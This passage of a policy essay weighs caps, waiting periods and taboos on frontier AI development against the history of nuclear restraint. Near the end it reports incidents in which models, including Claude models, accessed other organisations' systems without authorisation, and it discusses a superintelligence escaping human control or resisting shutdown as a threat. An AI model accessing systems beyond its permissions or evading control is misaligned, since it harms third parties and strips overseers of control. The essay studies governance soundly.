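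A cap on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that developers publish for anyone to run. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the leading models of this kind. Ivanov doubts we can assume the same of the most advanced private models, but if it is true of them, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress.

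Each year of nuclear non-use gave governments more reason to expect another, but a cap might also become harder to keep over time. Researchers would keep finding better training methods that their companies were not allowed to use, and a company that broke the cap could use all of them at once. In the coordination game, if these methods raised the payoff from breaking the cap alone from 3 to 3.9, each side would have to be 91 per cent sure that the other would keep it, instead of 50 per cent.

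Larsen and colleagues accept most of these problems but still support the cap, provided an independent party judges compliance. They think people would notice the worst cheating and could improve the rule, and that the delay would be worthwhile even if faster progress followed. They would also prefer to limit research on better training methods, to keep the temptation from growing. That research would be much harder to observe than a training run, because a researcher can think of a better method without using a data centre.

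Other lines have similar weaknesses. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) proposed a hard limit on the amount of computation used to train a model, with checks built into the hardware. Computation is easier to measure than capability. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the limit would have kept developers from building systems far beyond those of that time. But better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation, so what a fixed limit allows would become more capable every year.

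Amodei would rather limit what companies do with a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Outsiders could easily check the dates, but they would need access to a company's internal work to know whether its researchers were waiting. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

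### What one company's restraint buys

Anthropic has also held back on its own, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

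The waiting period gives the rest of the world very little extra time. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though they think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, as does its rivals' work. The company will also try a 14-day version. Lifland expects that keeping this up while AI increasingly took over AI research would delay full automation by about two weeks.

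The delay may matter more as a signal. Patell and Guest explain that mobilising troops shows resolve because it is expensive. A company that gives up weeks of its lead likewise gives its rivals stronger evidence of its resolve than a statement would. OpenAI says it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, and that this hurt its competitive position. The halt in nuclear testing spread in much the same way, as one government's pause encouraged the next. But the superpowers had already tested enough to be confident in their arsenals, while no AI company has reached a point where it could stop and keep most of what it wants.

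Amodei also relies on reputation. Under Anthropic's "Race to the Top" policy, as he calls it, the company adopts responsible practices and lets competition for staff and customers push other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says rivals then become much more interested in it. This is his own account of his company's influence. Such competition could plausibly spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it gives rivals less reason to copy one that would make them lose the lead.

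Governments have so far added little. On 29 September President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. These controls could help verify a limit on development, but the accord does not set one.

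Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China raced ahead regardless, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Lifland's group disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe and how likely China is to reciprocate. Any convention depends on the expectation that the other side will reciprocate.

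### Could building superintelligence become unthinkable?

A taboo would restrain a developer even if rivals went ahead. In October 2025 more than 800 prominent people, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public consented. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, signed the call and argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* in June 2026. He compares the danger to nuclear war but points out that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states for a global ban.

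Both of these are proposals for a law and don't amount to a taboo. The 2025 call includes conditions for its own repeal, so it would not meet Müller's strict definition. Browne appeals mainly to interest, arguing that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that nobody can enjoy the benefits of a superintelligence that kills everyone. If leaders believed this, they would hold back for their own sake, an extreme case of self-deterrence, and would hardly need to trust each other.

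Leaders who think disaster is possible but not certain are harder to restrain. Applied to AI, Powell's formula for the largest risk worth running is (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*), where *w* is the value of building superintelligence safely, *s* the loss from holding back and *d* the loss from disaster. With the earlier values of 1, 1 and 99, a leader should accept a risk of up to 2 per cent. If holding back would let a hostile state win, *s* might be 50, which would raise the acceptable risk to 51 per cent. A leader who put the risk at 10 per cent would refuse to build in the first case but build in the second.

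The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a more openly moral case in 2023. He argued that a public backlash could slow AI more than regulation would, by making AI research as disreputable as arms dealing. Talented people would leave, investors would stay away, and families would be ashamed of relatives in the field. He thought AI researchers would be easy to drive out because they were used to prestige and had well-paid alternatives. He also thought that generations of films and novels about dangerous machines had prepared the public for such a backlash.

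Miller expected the backlash to come from lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence. Those grievances would concern AI systems that people already use, so the public might demand rules on chatbots but not on superintelligence research. The stigma would also have to affect researchers wherever they worked. If it drove out the most conscientious people in one country, the work could be left to others who cared less.

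AI is also much more useful in daily life than a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within months of its release. Companies make money from each improvement, and a person who uses a chatbot every day is unlikely to see its next version as an abomination. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their supplement that people associate AI with harmless tools, but argue that a ban on advanced research could leave existing chatbots in place. Such a ban would resemble the limit on human cloning, which allowed research on animal cloning to continue. But AI companies finance themselves partly by promising better models, so a ban on advanced research would cost them much more than the ban on human cloning cost anyone.

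Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear analogy misleads more than it helps. A state can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas an AI system that helps design drugs could also help design a nerve agent. In 2023 companies built 51 notable AI models and governments built two. Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall it. Klyman and Piliero therefore favour norms for how states use AI, such as a promise by the United States and China to limit its use in influence operations. Such norms are sensible if the danger lies in what people do with AI, but they would not help if, as Browne believes, a superintelligent system would be dangerous as soon as it existed.

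They do grant one useful similarity, that advanced AI also depends on scarce physical inputs. When they wrote, the United States and China held more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. Those two governments could therefore do a lot to enforce limits, at least for as long as training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips.

A taboo also needs something definite to forbid, and people do not agree on what superintelligence is. Browne's definition includes the ability to evade human control, so a company that expects its system to obey can deny that it is building superintelligence. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American official could now take a proposal to prohibit superintelligence to mean prohibiting all AI.

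### Starting quickly and lasting

A convention could begin within months, because a few companies could announce a limit and start monitoring one another. But it could also end if one company merely came under suspicion of cheating. If five companies keep to a cap, and each has a 2 per cent chance every year of being wrongly suspected by the others, the cap has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a false alarm. Inspectors who could dispel four out of five suspicions before they spread would raise that chance to 82 per cent. An AI limit would therefore need inspectors from the start, unlike nuclear non-use, because governments rarely have to wonder whether someone has used a nuclear weapon.

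A taboo would be less sensitive to suspected breaches, and could survive a real one if others condemned it. He Jiankui's experiment, for example, did not lead other scientists to accept editing babies' genes. But the nuclear taboo took more than a decade to form even after Hiroshima, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. A taboo on AI development might come too late if it took as long to form.

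Newcomers are a problem for limits based on either a bargain or a stigma. A company founded in 2035 would not have taken part in the original bargain and might never have absorbed the stigma. If better algorithms also reduced the computation needed, more newcomers could afford to build the restricted systems. A company that refused on principle to break the limits could do more to preserve them in a small group of companies than in a large one, for the same reason that a few states with an absolute taboo might stop a cascade of nuclear use.

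The most promising way to combine the two may be to start with a limit based on self-interest and let it acquire moral force. Lewis and Tannenwald both describe how this can happen. For example, an executive who has told a legislature for years that going past a safety threshold would be reckless would find it hard to defend going past it. New employees would learn the rule as part of the job. But the nuclear case only partly supports this approach, because moral revulsion came early and helped create the limit that states later kept out of self-interest.

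People would also find some limits easier to moralise than others. Few would be horrified by a perplexity slightly below the agreed number. OpenAI's limits are meant to rise as safety improves and human abilities grow, and people rarely treat a line as sacred if they expect it to move. A rule about conduct would be easier to moralise. Kaplan writes that companies must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build their successors with nobody in charge. The public could understand that as an act and condemn it. Amodei warns that it is the far end of a spectrum, since companies have long used AI for small parts of the work. But doctors also draw moral lines through a continuous range of risk, and the ethics boards that held up challenge trials show how firmly people can keep to a rule against proceeding without approval.

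### If the first breach is the catastrophe

All of this assumes that the world could survive a breach and learn from it. Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed enormous numbers of people, but governments and publics were still able to build a restraint afterwards. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, nobody might be left to condemn its makers. Browne writes that humanity will not get a second chance, and Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement says there may be no warning. The nuclear record would then be a poor guide, because a restraint that usually holds would not be good enough. With a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year, a limit has only a 61 per cent chance of lasting fifty years without one.

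One reply is that nuclear deterrence faced much the same problem. No one had experienced a war between two large nuclear arsenals, yet leaders feared one enough to act with great caution. Brodie worked out much of the reasoning behind deterrence in 1946, before such a war was possible. But it helped that everyone had seen photographs of a destroyed city, whereas nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Informed people also disagree about whether it would be a disaster. Amodei, for example, thinks the right choices could make the risks very small.

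A better reply is to set the limit well short of the danger. Companies could then break it without destroying anything, and others could detect the breach, punish it and tighten the rules. Smaller failures already have some influence. Before the White House accord, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had reached beyond their test environments. In four of them, Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. The signatories' response was mild, but it came without a catastrophe. They agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.

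A limit set this far below the point where systems become dangerous also forbids safe and valuable ones, so companies have more to gain by breaking it and the public has less reason to be outraged when they do. Repeated harmless breaches could lead people to conclude that the limit was unnecessary. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so a government that thought it had left a wide margin might have left none.
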